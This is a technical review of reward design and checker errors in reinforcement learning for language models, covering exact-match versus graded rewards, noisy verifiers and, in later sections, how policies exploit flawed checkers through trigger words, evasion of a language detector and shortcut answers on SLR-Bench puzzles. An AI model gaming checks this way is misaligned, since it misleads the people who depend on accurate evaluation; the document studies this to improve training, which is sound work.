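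The researchers also primed each model by fine-tuning it on film quotations, one in five of which was the target line. The primed Qwen3-1.7B started at 14.04% and reached 98.7% with the exact-match reward, but did worse with edit distance. They suggest that edit distance gives too little incentive to produce the exact line instead of a close approximation. The target line has 68 characters and omits the apostrophe in "you're", so an output that includes the apostrophe fails the exact match but still scores 0.986 on edit distance.

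GRPO gives that difference little weight in a mixed group. Suppose one rollout is exact, three have the apostrophe, and four are unrelated sentences that score 0.25. The exact rollout gets an advantage of 1.03 and each near miss gets 0.99, so training reinforces the misspelt target and the ordinary spelling almost equally. With exact match, the exact rollout gets 2.65 and all the others get −0.38. A primed model produces the line often enough for most groups to provide this sharper signal. But edit distance did worse than exact match with only one of the four primed models. The other three passed 90% with both rewards.

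A second experiment used a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with exact match and 92.2% after training with partial credit. A 32-billion-parameter language model, rather than a fixed rule, assigned the partial credit by judging each solution against five milestones that the researchers had written for this problem. The result shows what an almost ideal graded reward can do, but few training sets include such a reward.

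Even under this reward, a model could earn 0.6 without the right answer, either by answering 118, which counts the pair (0, 0) twice, or by reaching all five milestones. A version of the model that the researchers had trained to avoid the correct answer, 117, rose to an average reward of about 0.6 without ever giving it. Clay and colleagues interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. It also looks as if the model had earned all the credit available for a wrong answer.

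### Speech recognition on clean and noisy recordings

Real speech recognisers start out much better than the film models because they already get most words right. Shivakumar and colleagues trained Amazon's two-billion-parameter recogniser with three rewards: minus the word error rate (WER), minus the edit count, and exact match with the whole transcript. The table gives the resulting WERs in per cent. The TED talks and meetings were not in the training data.

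| Test recordings | Before | Minus WER | Minus edit count | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.74 | 3.93 |
| Audiobooks in five languages | 5.48 | 5.49 | 5.64 | 5.62 |
| European Parliament speeches | 10.12 | 9.47 | 9.51 | 9.76 |
| People's Speech (varied, often noisy) | 23.5 | 21.53 | 21.48 | 22.29 |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 56.0 | 20.0 | 22.84 | 19.95 |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 87.88 | 37.59 | 38.52 | 37.59 |

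On People's Speech, the exact-match reward produced about three fifths of the improvement that the WER reward did. The researchers attribute this to how rarely a model with a high error rate produces a perfect transcript. If errors were independent, a recogniser with a WER of 23.5% would transcribe a ten-word sentence perfectly 7% of the time and a thirty-word sentence 0.03% of the time. At a WER of 5.48%, the chances would be 57% and 18%. Real errors cluster, so perfect transcripts are more common than this, but the chance of one still falls quickly with length.

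Shivakumar and colleagues judge exact match to be about as good as WER on clean recordings. This is weak support for exact match, because there was little to learn. No reward lowered the average error rate on the audiobooks, and only the two graded rewards lowered it on the TED talks.

Exact match did as well as WER on the meetings, which had the highest error rates. This is consistent with the explanation, because the policy trained only on other recordings, where perfect transcripts were more common, and what it learned carried over to the meetings. It mostly learned to stop inventing text. On the headset recordings, insertions fell from 38.4 per 100 words to 2.8 with the WER reward, 2.7 with exact match and 5.6 with the edit count. Substitutions fell only from 7.3 to 6.3, and deletions rose slightly. Exact match can teach a policy not to invent text because a single invented word reduces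 the reward to 0.

The eight-billion-parameter recogniser, trained with the WER reward, improved even more. On the distant-microphone recordings, its insertions fell from 195.4 to 9.0 per 100 words, while its deletions rose from 17.4 to 20.2.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the smaller differences. For the distant microphone, the WER and exact-match results are identical in the total and in all three types of error, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. On the headset recordings, the 2.84-point gap between minus WER and minus the edit count may be chance, since GRPO's full formula makes those two rewards equivalent, and that gap is larger than any in the table between WER and exact match.

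The gap between the exact-match and WER rewards also depends on the training algorithm. It roughly halved when the team adopted some of DAPO's changes, including a looser limit on raising the probability of unlikely tokens. With those changes, the exact-match reward reached 21.71% on People's Speech and the WER reward reached 21.30%.

### Words, characters and length

A designer who chooses a graded reward still has to decide which distance to use. In *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) compared six reward combinations while adapting a recogniser to customers' telephone calls to banks. Privacy law makes such calls hard to collect, so the training set had 25 hours of synthetic speech and only one hour of real calls. The recogniser's WER before this training was 66.44%, including 42.18 insertions per 100 words. A length term in the reward penalises a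 transcript for having more or fewer tokens than the reference.

| Reward | Insertions | Deletions | Substitutions | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 3.82 | 4.46 | 8.48 | 16.77 | 11.63 |
| CER + length | 4.22 | 3.67 | 8.91 | 16.81 | 11.02 |
| WER + CER + length | 4.69 | 3.89 | 8.74 | 17.32 | 11.68 |
| WER + length | 4.52 | 4.48 | 8.42 | 17.42 | 12.47 |
| WER + CER | 5.63 | 4.11 | 8.53 | 18.27 | 12.63 |
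| CER | 5.97 | 3.50 | 8.98 | 18.46 | 11.97 |

Training on plain WER gave the lowest word error rate, and Kumar and colleagues take this as confirmation that training should target the measure that matters. The CER results fit that principle less well, because training on CER alone gave a worse CER than training on WER did.

Insertions explain most of the differences. They range from 3.82 to 5.97, while substitutions hardly vary. One possible reason is that CER penalises short invented words only lightly. An extra "a" counts as a full error in WER, but in CER it counts for much less than a wrong long word. This would also explain why the length term helped when the reward included CER and hurt when it was WER alone, since WER already penalises each extra word in full. The differences are small, however. In the same study, increasing synthetic speech from 25 to 54 hours with the WER reward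 changed the error rate by 3.55 points, twice the gap between the best and worst rewards.

The larger finding is that scoring the whole transcript lowered WER from 36.71% with ordinary supervised training to 22.09% with GRPO, using 54 hours of synthetic speech and no real calls. Insertions fell from 24.79 to 8.39 per 100 words, while deletions doubled from 2.55 to 5.15. Supervised training teaches the model to predict each next word after a correct beginning, so it is never trained to recover from its own runaway text. Some transcripts of short calls ended in dozens or hundreds of invented tokens. After GRPO, the model's confidence dropped sharply once the speech had ended, which made it more likely to stop.

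With 54 hours of real calls instead, GRPO alone did slightly worse than supervised training, at 10.78% against 10.27%. GRPO after supervised training did best, at 9.49%. The study didn't test exact match, but Amazon's meeting results suggest that it might have removed many of the same insertions.

### Code patches that almost never match

Software patches are the clearest case against exact matching of text. Wei and colleagues trained a second version of their bug-fixing model, replacing the SequenceMatcher similarity with an all-or-nothing comparison and keeping the rest of the training the same. A well-formed patch scored 1 if it was identical to the developers' patch and 0 otherwise. The model wrote more than 800,000 patches over 1,600 steps of 512 rollouts each, but its average reward was still about zero at the end. A fix can be written in too many ways for one to match the developers'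 text by chance.

The two versions produced correctly formatted edits about equally often, presumably because both had the same penalty for bad format. Given the right files, the original Llama model fixed 5.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and the similarity-trained model fixed 34.8%. Much of that rise could come from learning to write edits that a program can apply. But the exact-match version learned the format too and still fixed fewer bugs, so the similarity-trained model learned something besides format from its reward.

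The experiment does not show that all-or-nothing rewards are unsuitable for code, because identical text is a poor definition of a correct patch and passing every test is a more natural one. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used that definition for competition programming, with a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward raised the models' scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, by 2.4 to 4.7 points. The NVIDIA team had first removed problems that a smaller model always solved and problems that a very strong model never solved, leaving about 9,800. This selection makes mixed groups more likely, which all-or-nothing rewards depend on.

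For software patches, where running the tests takes a lot of compute, the same team tested two measures of similarity as rewards. One compares the text of the patches. The other is the probability that a 72-billion-parameter language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether two patches do the same thing. Under both measures, a patch that changes nothing scores 0. The team also tried replacing every similarity below 0.5 with 0. The table shows the percentage of issues that a 14-billion-parameter model fixed, averaged over four runs.

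| Reward | Correct files supplied | Files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Text similarity | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Text similarity, below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Judged similarity | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Judged similarity, below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.9 | 42.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that text similarity below 0.5 is unreliable guidance, but their evidence is weak. The conclusion is plausible, since two patches to the same file can share many surrounding lines even if one of them changes the wrong function. Removing the low scores improved results by 0.2 and 0.4 points, or one and two issues out of 500. The share of issues that the model fixed at least once in four attempts rose by more, 1.0 and 1.2 points. These results are consistent with low similarity being misleading, but they don't establish 0.5 as the threshold.

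### When partly right becomes good enough

Tests can give partial credit as well, in the form of the share of tests passed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, trained models to revise a program over several turns and decided against this reward. In preliminary experiments, it had encouraged models to keep writing partly correct programs. They give no figures for this, so it is a practitioner's warning and not a measured effect. Their replacement has four steps:

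- 1.0 for passing every test;
- 0.2 for passing at least half;
- 0 for passing some, but fewer than half;
- −0.1 for passing none.

Suppose four programs in a group pass 0%, 90%, 90% and 100% of the tests. With the pass rate as the reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.72, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.74, so it reinforces the two flawed programs about two thirds as strongly as the correct one. With the stepped reward, the advantages are −1.04, −0.31, −0.31 and 1.65, so training discourages the flawed programs, though less than the one that fails every test. If no program passes every test, the steps still rank one that passes 60% above one that passes 10%, so the policy can still learn from the group. The full reward in *COBALT* keeps a small continuous term, weighted at 0.1, for improving on earlier attempts.

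*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) reports a similar fix. Small models had to gather information and then commit to a set of items. The first reward gave 0.20 for an exactly right set and 0.65 for recall, precision and sufficiency combined, and the models learned to pad their answers. A padded set that contained everything necessary lost only the 0.20 and part of the 0.15 for precision, so the models could include doubtful items to avoid missing a necessary one and lose little reward. The revised reward gives 0.50 for exactness and deducts 0.05 for each surplus item.

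A reward can thus score the perfect answer highest and still train the policy to give imperfect ones. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) addresses a different risk, that partial credit might change which policy is best. It divides a reference solution into points and rewards each part of the model's reasoning for the progress it makes through them. A policy that jumped straight to a late point would otherwise lose the credit for the earlier ones, so the method gives full credit for any point that later progress has made unnecessary. With this change, the best policies are the same as under the all-or-nothing reward.

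This guarantee is useful, but it applies to the best possible policy, not necessarily the one that training reaches. In the film task, the target line earns the maximum under both rewards, but the primed Qwen3-1.7B learned it less well with edit distance.

### The conditions that favour each reward

The policy's starting success rate matters most. Partial credit did better when full successes were too rare to appear in most groups but the failures still differed in useful ways, as with the unprimed Qwen3-1.7B, People's Speech and the software patches. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training a model with 0.8 billion parameters to give short answers to questions using a search tool. It compares exact match, a score for the overlap between the answer and the key, and that score plus a format reward. Exact match did worst in all three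 repetitions, even when the test was exact match. It still taught the model a great deal, as average accuracy rose from 9.2% to between 27.1% and 30.7%. The paper proposes that exact match gives too little spread in rewards within groups, but does not establish this.

Exact match did as well as partial credit or better when the policy already succeeded fairly often, as with Qwen2-7B and the primed models, or when the designers had chosen problems of suitable difficulty, as in *Nemotron-Cascade*. It also suits tasks where a near miss has no value to the user. For example, a program that fails one test may not be useful, even though a transcript with one wrong word still is.

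When a task has several requirements of unequal difficulty, the starting success rates alone are not enough to choose safely between partial credit and an all-or-nothing reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes training models to satisfy two constraints, with a reward of either 0.5 for each one met or 1 only when both were met. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit sometimes taught only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. This was probably because outputs satisfying the easy constraint became so common that the policy stopped producing alternatives. In other cases with a similar imbalance, partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. A designer therefore has to track each requirement separately during a trial run.

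## What do a checker's mistakes do to training?

Training can only teach a model what the checker scores, and audits show that checkers make mistakes. Some mistakes barely affect the trained model and others ruin it. The damage depends less on how often the checker is wrong than on whether the policy can learn to cause the mistakes.

### Random errors

Suppose a checker errs at random. It rewards a wrong answer with probability a, its false-positive rate, and rejects a right answer with probability b, its false-negative rate. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong answer earns a. The difference is the average learning signal:

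J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

J is Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts answers at random, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

For example, suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of right ones (b = 0.2), so that J is 0.7, and the policy solves a question 25% of the time. The average reward is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.275. Right answers score 0.525 above this on average, and wrong answers 0.175 below it. With a perfect checker, these distances would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the errors shrink both by a factor of 0.7. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors also change, so its shrinkage is not exactly J.

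J describes an average over many groups. If the policy solves a question only 2% of the time, the same checker gives about six of every seven rewards to wrong answers. Right answers still score higher on average, but most groups that contain a reward reinforce a wrong answer.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. They treat each question as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering, and follow the total probability p of the wrong ones. With one right way and one wrong way, GRPO changes p at the rate

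−η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers gradually die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts with no consistent direction. If it is below zero, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. A J of 0.5 would mean roughly twice as many steps.

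They tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, using 10,239 Python programming problems and groups of eight rollouts. They treated the verdict of each problem's tests as correct, then flipped it at random, independently for each rollout. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 updates.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
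|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction each time. Training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, so the runs don't establish that noise leaves the end point unchanged. In Rad and colleagues' model, noise does change the end point if training includes a KL penalty, a common term that pulls the policy back towards its starting version. The pull balances the learning signal at a level that depends on J, so a noisier checker leaves more wrong answers however long training lasts.

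At a J of 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues cite this as support for their prediction about late training, but that prediction implies the opposite. It says that errors shrink with the square of training time when there are no false negatives, and only in proportion to time when there are some. Their formula for the gap between right and wrong answers, J/σ, explains the result better. On a question solved 12.8% of the time, it gives 1.56 for the checker with only false negatives and 0.68 for the one with only false positives. The formula assumes a very large group, and for groups of eight the first value is only about a quarter larger than the second.

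### Flipping by question, by group or by rollout

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems with PPO. They flipped the rewards for some questions, so that every right answer to those questions got 0 and every wrong answer got 1. The model started at 5% on MATH-500 and peaked at 75.85% with no questions flipped. With 40% flipped, it still peaked at 72.02%, although J was only 0.2. With 50% flipped, J was 0 and training failed.

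The small loss at 40% is weak evidence that the model learned from noisy verdicts. In another run, the researchers ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". That model peaked at 70.21% before its performance declined, so most of the rise from 5% didn't require any information about which answers were right.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared several ways of distributing random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and scored it on 90 others by the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, they flipped every verdict in a group at once. Without flips, the average score late in training was 89.0%. It stayed within one point of that at flip rates up to 20%, and was about two points lower at 30%. Peak scores fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. These estimates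 are rough: at a 20% flip rate, the 95% confidence interval includes a loss of almost three points.

A whole-group flip reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If it happens with probability p, an advantage of A averages (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A, which is J times A because a and b both equal p. This holds when every output has the correct format. At a flip rate of 50%, Plesner and colleagues' model still improved from 48.7% to a peak of 59.9%. It may have improved because they never flipped the penalty for leaving out a code block.

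Flipping rollouts separately did more damage than flipping whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the peak score was 86.4% with separate flips, 89.1% with whole-group flips and 90.0% with none, although the 86.4% is based on only two runs. The difference probably comes from groups in which every answer fails every test. Plesner and colleagues used groups of 16, and a whole-group flip leaves all 16 answers in such a group with identical rewards, so the policy learns nothing from them. Separate flips at 10% reward at least one of the 16 wrong answers 81% of the time, and if they reward exactly one, it gets an advantage of nearly 4. Lv and colleagues had flipped by question because they assumed that separate flips hardly matter.

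### Wrong answer keys

If a question's answer key is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer to it, so b is 1 and J is −a, where a is the share of wrong answers that match the key. When the key is an arbitrary wrong number, a is close to 0 and the policy learns almost nothing from the question. But if the key is a mistake the policy often makes, a is large, and training on the question reinforces that mistake each time.

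Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys taken from its own wrong answers, after removing those that had been marked wrong but were actually right. When every key was wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did after training on correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded only for boxing an answer. Averaged over their tests, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%.

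The training reward averaged 149% higher on wrong keys than on correct ones because the model already favoured the wrong answers, so the reward didn't reveal the errors. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which easy rewards for familiar mistakes remove the incentive to look for other answers. The model's outputs became less varied, and when given several attempts at each question, it solved fewer questions than it had before training. With half the keys wrong, five alternatives to plain GRPO, including DAPO and a method that corrects for a known error rate, didn't restore the lost performance.

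Using random whole numbers as answer keys did even more damage, leaving the model less accurate than before training. J would be almost zero here, so it doesn't explain this. Accidental matches may be responsible, since the only match in one of Zhu and Kang's groups of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, however senseless its reasoning.

Zhu and Kang's findings don't conflict with Lv and colleagues', though Zhu and Kang present them as evidence against the claim that RLVR tolerates noise and criticise Lv and colleagues' random flips as unrealistic. Those flips reward all the wrong answers to a question equally, so they don't favour any particular mistake. They also had no chance to accumulate, because accuracy had levelled off within 150 updates. That was less than one pass through the 57,000 problems, so the policy had not trained on the same flipped question twice. A wrong key rewards the same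 mistake every time the question comes up, and Zhu and Kang trained their model for three passes through the data.

Wrong answer keys can do less harm than flipped verdicts. With half the keys wrong, the correct half still provide a J of 1, and Zhu and Kang's model finished a little over three points below the clean run on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues' model failed to learn when half the verdicts were flipped, which makes J 0.

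The harm from wrong keys also varies with the model and the task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which each wrong key was the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong keys, results mostly stayed close to those of clean training. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong keys. Llama models did worse in those subjects once 50% of the keys were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

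Real annotation errors can do as much damage. On the BIRD database questions, where 62% of the sampled examples needed correction, Zhu and Kang compared training five models on the original examples with training them on the corrected ones. Training on the originals gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. Plainly wrong answer keys seem to be far rarer in school mathematics sets, and the loss of 1.5 points at a 10% error rate suggests that a few of them would do little harm.

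### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted checker errors that the policy could exploit on every question, unlike random flips or wrong keys. They chose sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check these exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the Allen Institute's OLMo3-7B for up to 500 updates, each using 64 new questions with four rollouts per question. The policy trained on the verdicts of a deliberately flawed checker, while a correct one measured the oracle reward.

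The table gives the percentage of new sums each model answered correctly in one attempt after training. The models often used \[, the LaTeX symbol that opens a displayed formula.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
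| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers if the output contains \[ | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers if the output lacks \[ | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

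Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, the oracle reward lags behind that of clean training but ends up close to it. Random errors and formatting errors mostly caused delays. When the checker rejected outputs containing \[, the policy first stopped writing the symbol and then learned from accurate verdicts.

"Delay" understates what happened in some OLMo runs, though. Randomly rejecting half of the right answers lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points, more than twice the loss from randomly accepting half of the wrong ones. J is 0.5 in both cases. Rad and colleagues found the opposite ordering, so it isn't clear which kind of random error is worse in general. Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but the way they planted the errors gives the same advantages if the rates are swapped, so their experiment can't show which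 is worse.

Even a checker designed to reject every right answer written in English caused only a longer delay. It rejected nearly all right answers at first, but rejections soon became less common because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo, still writing in English, inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify the text.

With the near-miss tolerances, the oracle reward plateaued: it rose, then stalled well below the clean result. If the right answer is 79.637, a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about the fiftieth update, the checker was accepting nearly all the wrong answers too. Almost every group was then silent, so the reward no longer pushed the policy towards more exact answers. The plateaus also represent less learning than the table suggests. Untrained Qwen rises from 20.6% to 53.3% when its sampling favours likelier tokens more strongly,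 so much of the improvement to between 64% and 69% could come from greater consistency rather than better arithmetic.

In a collapse, the oracle reward eventually falls, sometimes to almost zero. Rewarding "python" caused a collapse in both models. The same three patterns appeared in runs with different random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why "Certainly" stalled training and "python" ruined it

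Either word earned full reward whatever the answer, but the policy behaved differently depending on which word was rewarded. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened with it and then worked through the sum as usual. When it was "python", the policy wrote a short program and made up the output, because it could not run code. In one case it gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Once every output contained the rewarded word, the flawed checker scored them all 1, so the reward no longer favoured any change in the policy. The "Certainly" model kept the arithmetic it had learned by then, while the "python" model kept inventing results.

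Egashira and colleagues measure this difference using what they call conditional advantage. They compute each output's advantage using the correct checker, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger. A positive value means the trigger tends to appear in correct outputs. Suppose a group of four has two right answers and two wrong ones, with advantages of 1 and −1. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If it appears in both wrong answers and one right answer, its conditional advantage is −0.33.

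They then tested about 60 three-token phrases as triggers, each in its own training run. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's outputs. The table shows four of the phrases.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
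| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that accompany correct work led to plateaus, because the policy learned them along with good arithmetic and the rewards then stopped distinguishing right sums from wrong ones. The effect of phrases that accompany bad work depended on how common they were at the start. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" has almost the same conditional advantage but started out less than half as common, and it faded as correct sums became more common.

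Rad and colleagues' model may explain why a rare trigger can fade even though it always earns full reward. In that model, when several ways of answering earn the same reward, the one that is most common at the start displaces the others. A correct sum and a triggered output both score 1, so ordinary correct answers can displace a rare trigger. Gupta and Joshi's survey summarises the finding as a product, conditional advantage times starting frequency, but that product doesn't fit the four examples. The products for "let me verify" and "reason step by" are both negative and differ by a factor of two, yet training on one was nearly clean and training on the other collapsed.

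### A narrower tolerance that did more harm

Egashira and colleagues also halved the checker's tolerance by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo.

A checker that wrongly accepts answers only above the right one, or only below it, pushes the policy to err in the same direction. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy is imprecise. If the checker accepts 90 to 110, the policy has the best chance of a reward when it aims at 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105, because a policy that aims at 100 and falls slightly short gets no reward.

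Near-miss errors of this kind also occur outside experiments, since the ModelScope checker and the cascade in Xin's audit both accept answers within a relative difference of 0.0001. Egashira and colleagues tried the same tolerance on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. Its progress stalled, and at every looser tolerance they tried, its accuracy fell during training. They suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding those gave it little to improve. For an answer near 1,000, a tolerance of 0.0001 allows an error of about 0.1, which is large in a sum with three or more decimal places. The tolerance would matter much less for small whole numbers.

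### Alternating with a correct checker

If a correct checker is impractical to use for every update, a developer could use it for only some of them. Egashira and colleagues tested this with their flawed checkers. When they used the correct checker once every ten updates, the errors that had made training plateau only delayed its progress. With the error that had caused collapse, the same schedule only slowed the decline, and preventing it required the correct checker every second update.

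In most cases the policy kept using the trigger, and the flawed checker still accepted nearly every wrong answer. But the policy also learned to do the sum correctly. The flawed checker then scored all the policy's outputs 1, so the policy learned nothing from those updates and in effect trained only on the correct checker's updates. An engineer watching for the trigger word would have concluded that the remedy had failed, although the oracle reward had recovered.

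### Why an early error rate predicts so little

The experiment with "reason step by" shows that a single measurement can mislead. The phrase appeared in 12.8% of outputs at the start, so the checker that rewarded it could have accepted at most about 15% of wrong answers. It rejected no right ones, so its initial J was about 0.85 or higher. The checker that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers had a J of only 0.5. Yet training with the phrase-rewarding checker left almost no correct answers, while training with the random one left OLMo at 87.4%.

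Rad and colleagues' formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of a reward. With a trigger, some wrong answers are rewarded every time and others never, and training makes the rewarded ones more common. The false-positive rate then rises, and the rate measured at the start describes outputs that the policy no longer produces. The false-negative rate usually falls during training. For the checker that rejected English, it was very high at first but fell as the policy learned to avoid the error.

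The same flawed checker can also ruin training for one model and be harmless to another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the checker that wrongly rewarded the word worked as well as a correct one. The harm also depended on how often the word earned the undeserved reward. When it did so only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit the word.

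Errors can interfere with one another. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded "Certainly" but let the rule against English override that reward, Qwen answered in Chinese and avoided the trigger, and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed under the same two rules. Measuring each error separately would not have predicted either result.

A more informative audit would identify which features the wrongly accepted answers share, how often the policy already produces those features, and whether they accompany good work. Even this audit would need repeating during training, because the policy's outputs change.

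### What 58 studies add

Gupta and Joshi apply Egashira and colleagues' distinction between random and systematic errors to a much wider set of experiments. They conclude that the structure of the errors determines what kind of damage they do, and their rate determines how severe that damage is. Random errors mostly slow learning, but they can also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed length or includes a KL penalty. False positives that the policy can trigger cause plateaus or collapse.

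The survey also identifies systematic errors that the policy can't easily exploit. In one example, incomplete tests for short Python problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 updates. Gupta and Joshi include Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys in this group because the policy can't choose which questions have them. Accuracy falls gradually as the number of wrong keys increases.

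The survey's evidence on naturally occurring false negatives is less reassuring than Egashira and colleagues' results with planted ones. In the *TinyV* experiments, training ended at 51.82% with an ordinary rule-based checker and at 54.46% when that checker's wrong rejections were corrected. Although a policy can learn to avoid a symbol that the checker mishandles, it can't avoid a question whose right answer is hard for the checker to recognise in any form.

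The evidence for distinguishing the structure of a checker's errors from their rate therefore extends beyond one arithmetic task, but it comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Several important results come from a single run, or from one policy paired with one judge.

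Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment when they flipped 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4, at which the theory predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept reasonable mathematics scores even with faulty rewards, while Llama3.1-8B gained nothing meaningful from them. Such rewards helped neither model on difficult logic puzzles, where neither started out strong. Some of the tolerance for noise in the published results may therefore come from what Qwen models already knew about mathematics.

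## How do models game checks on final answers?

Egashira and colleagues planted the faults that their models exploited, but models also find accidental ones. These usually occur where a checker tests for something close to what its designer wanted but easier to satisfy.

### Listing the trains instead of stating the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (April 2026) gives the clearest example. It uses tasks from SLR-Bench, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels each train as going east or west. The model must write the shortest rule that explains the labels, in a logic-programming language. In a tiny version, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer would be the code for "a train goes east if it has a red car".

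The checker applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle instead of comparing it with a reference text, because the same rule can be written in many ways. It accepts an answer that labels every eastbound train as eastbound and no westbound train as eastbound. If the puzzle has only an eastbound train0 and a westbound train1, the answer "train0 goes east" passes, even though it gives no rule for classifying any other train.

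To catch such answers, the researchers check every answer again on a copy of the puzzle with new names. Train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the colours and other properties stay the same. The rule about red cars still picks out t1, but the statement about train0 fails because nothing in the puzzle has that name any more. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

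The table gives the number of shortcuts in each difficulty tier, out of 250 puzzles. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. The last column counts only answers that still passed after the renaming.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
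| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

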